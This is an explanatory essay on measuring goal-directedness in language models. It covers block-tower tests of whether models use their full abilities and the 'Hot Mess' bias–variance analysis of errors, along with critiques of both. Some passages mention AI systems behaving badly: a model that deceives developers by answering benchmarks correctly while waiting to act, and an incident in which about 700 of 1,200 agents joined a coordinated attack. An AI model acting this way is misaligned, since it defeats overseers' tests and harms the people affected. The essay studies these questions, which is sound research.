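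This result weakens the inference that models pursue the outcomes they rank highly, but it has other possible explanations. A conscientious translator with strong political opinions may translate equally well for any client, and developers likewise train models to be useful on any topic. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. But their work did get worse when the cause was harmful, so a stated consequence can affect their effort. This effect seems to come from something more general than each model's own ranking, perhaps training to avoid helping with harm.

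### Whether models use the abilities they have

Unity is harder to test, since it concerns how the parts of a system work together. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, came close by asking whether models use all their relevant abilities when they have a goal. Shah was one of the researchers. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

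A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly. This is an advantage over measures based on success alone, which cannot distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of purpose.

The tasks involved up to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked. Each measurement contained a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so repeated measurements helped. When there are three blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model's towers would average 16.2 centimetres if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only job, but they actually average 15.9. With these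 invented figures, its score would be (15.9 − 15) / (16.2 − 15) = 0.75.

Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. They estimated what each model could achieve by testing its abilities separately and simulating a model that used them fully.

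Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead with poor estimates anyway.

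GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Across the eight models, skill at the separate tasks had little relation to goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in most cases in a similar order on a separate test in which a 15-block tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks with blocks. But the score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following its training to finish promptly or keep its answers short. That would be a conflict between goals, which reduces unity but isn't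 a lack of purpose.

Arghal and colleagues also warn that repeated failure may reflect limited ability. Their grid-walking agent performed well when they changed the grid without making it harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it.

### Splitting errors in two

Repeatability is the subject of a study from Anthropic's research fellowship programme. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the same wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They divided error into two parts:

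error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error, the share of the error that is random. In this invented example, the right answer is 10:

| Four answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
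| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 is as inaccurate as one that alternates between 6 and 14, but only the first looks like it is pursuing a wrong target.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were random. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

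Hägele and colleagues checked whether long reasoning might simply indicate a hard question by dividing the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more random. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes instead that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Another result from Hägele and colleagues also counts against length itself as the cause. When they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, the random share of errors fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

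Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less random, while those on the hardest questions stayed about as random or became more so. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so they seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

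Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers reward by mistake, since their tasks had clear right answers and couldn't test for that problem.

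### How much the split can show

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the paper's experiments. It also objects that the paper's definition of coherence doesn't track how well a model performs. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as highly incoherent because its very few errors are almost entirely random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

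The objection to the definition is important because variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the variance itself is smaller. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 9 and a variance of 9, and a larger one has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3. Error-incoherence is 50% for the small model and 75% for the larger one, yet the larger model makes only a third as much random error. The larger model would be the more dangerous of the two if the task were to take over a power station.

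In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researchers had measured how consistent a model's errors are across samples, not how few errors it makes or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The team revised the blog post, and the current version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

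Another of the researchers defended the main finding, writing that the effect of model size was complicated but the effect of longer tasks was extremely robust, and that more capable models will get longer tasks. They also thought that measured trends would predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments. They argued that AI companies were working to reduce total error but were putting no meaningful pressure on how it divided into bias and variance.

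RobertM had also complained that the paper assumes away models that deceive their developers. The reply was that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. That is right by definition, but a test would reveal the bias only if it included an occasion when the model would act. If the model answers every benchmark question correctly while it waits, there is no error to divide into bias and variance.

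### Random error and having a goal

Random errors are weak evidence that a system lacks a goal. A beginner's darts may land all over the board, but if someone moves the board to another wall, the beginner will throw at that wall instead. That change is better evidence that the beginner is aiming at the board than how closely the darts cluster. Similarly, the networks that imitated an optimiser moved towards the lowest point but drifted as their errors accumulated.

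A model can also pursue a goal strongly within each attempt even when its behaviour varies between attempts. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack. If joining counts as 1 and the intended behaviour as 0, the average is 0.58, bias² is 0.34 and variance is 0.24. About 42% of the error would then count as random, even though the agents that joined cooperated closely. The calculation is rough, because the agents influenced each other and didn't all have the same task. But it shows why low repeatability doesn't rule out a coordinated effort to do harm.

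Random errors still make some dangers less likely. A plan that takes years and depends on thousands of irreversible steps will probably fail if each step has a substantial chance of going wrong in a new way. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers, so developers can make some systems more repeatable without changing the model. This works for a forecast or a draft, but not for an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer.

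The experiments support Ngo's view of goal-directedness as several quantities that come in degrees. Larger models had more consistent preferences in *Utility Engineering*, but among the models that Everitt and colleagues tested, a model's skill was only weakly related to how fully it used its abilities. The share of errors that were random rose or fell with model size, depending on the task. A single score would hide these differences. Even coherence, one of Ngo's six criteria, needs to be divided if people also use the word to mean consistent preferences and repeatability.

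How closely these quantities are related is still uncertain, because the studies used different models and tasks, and most of the models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. A better test would give one group of current models all three kinds of task and check whether those with the most consistent preferences also use their abilities most fully and vary least between attempts.
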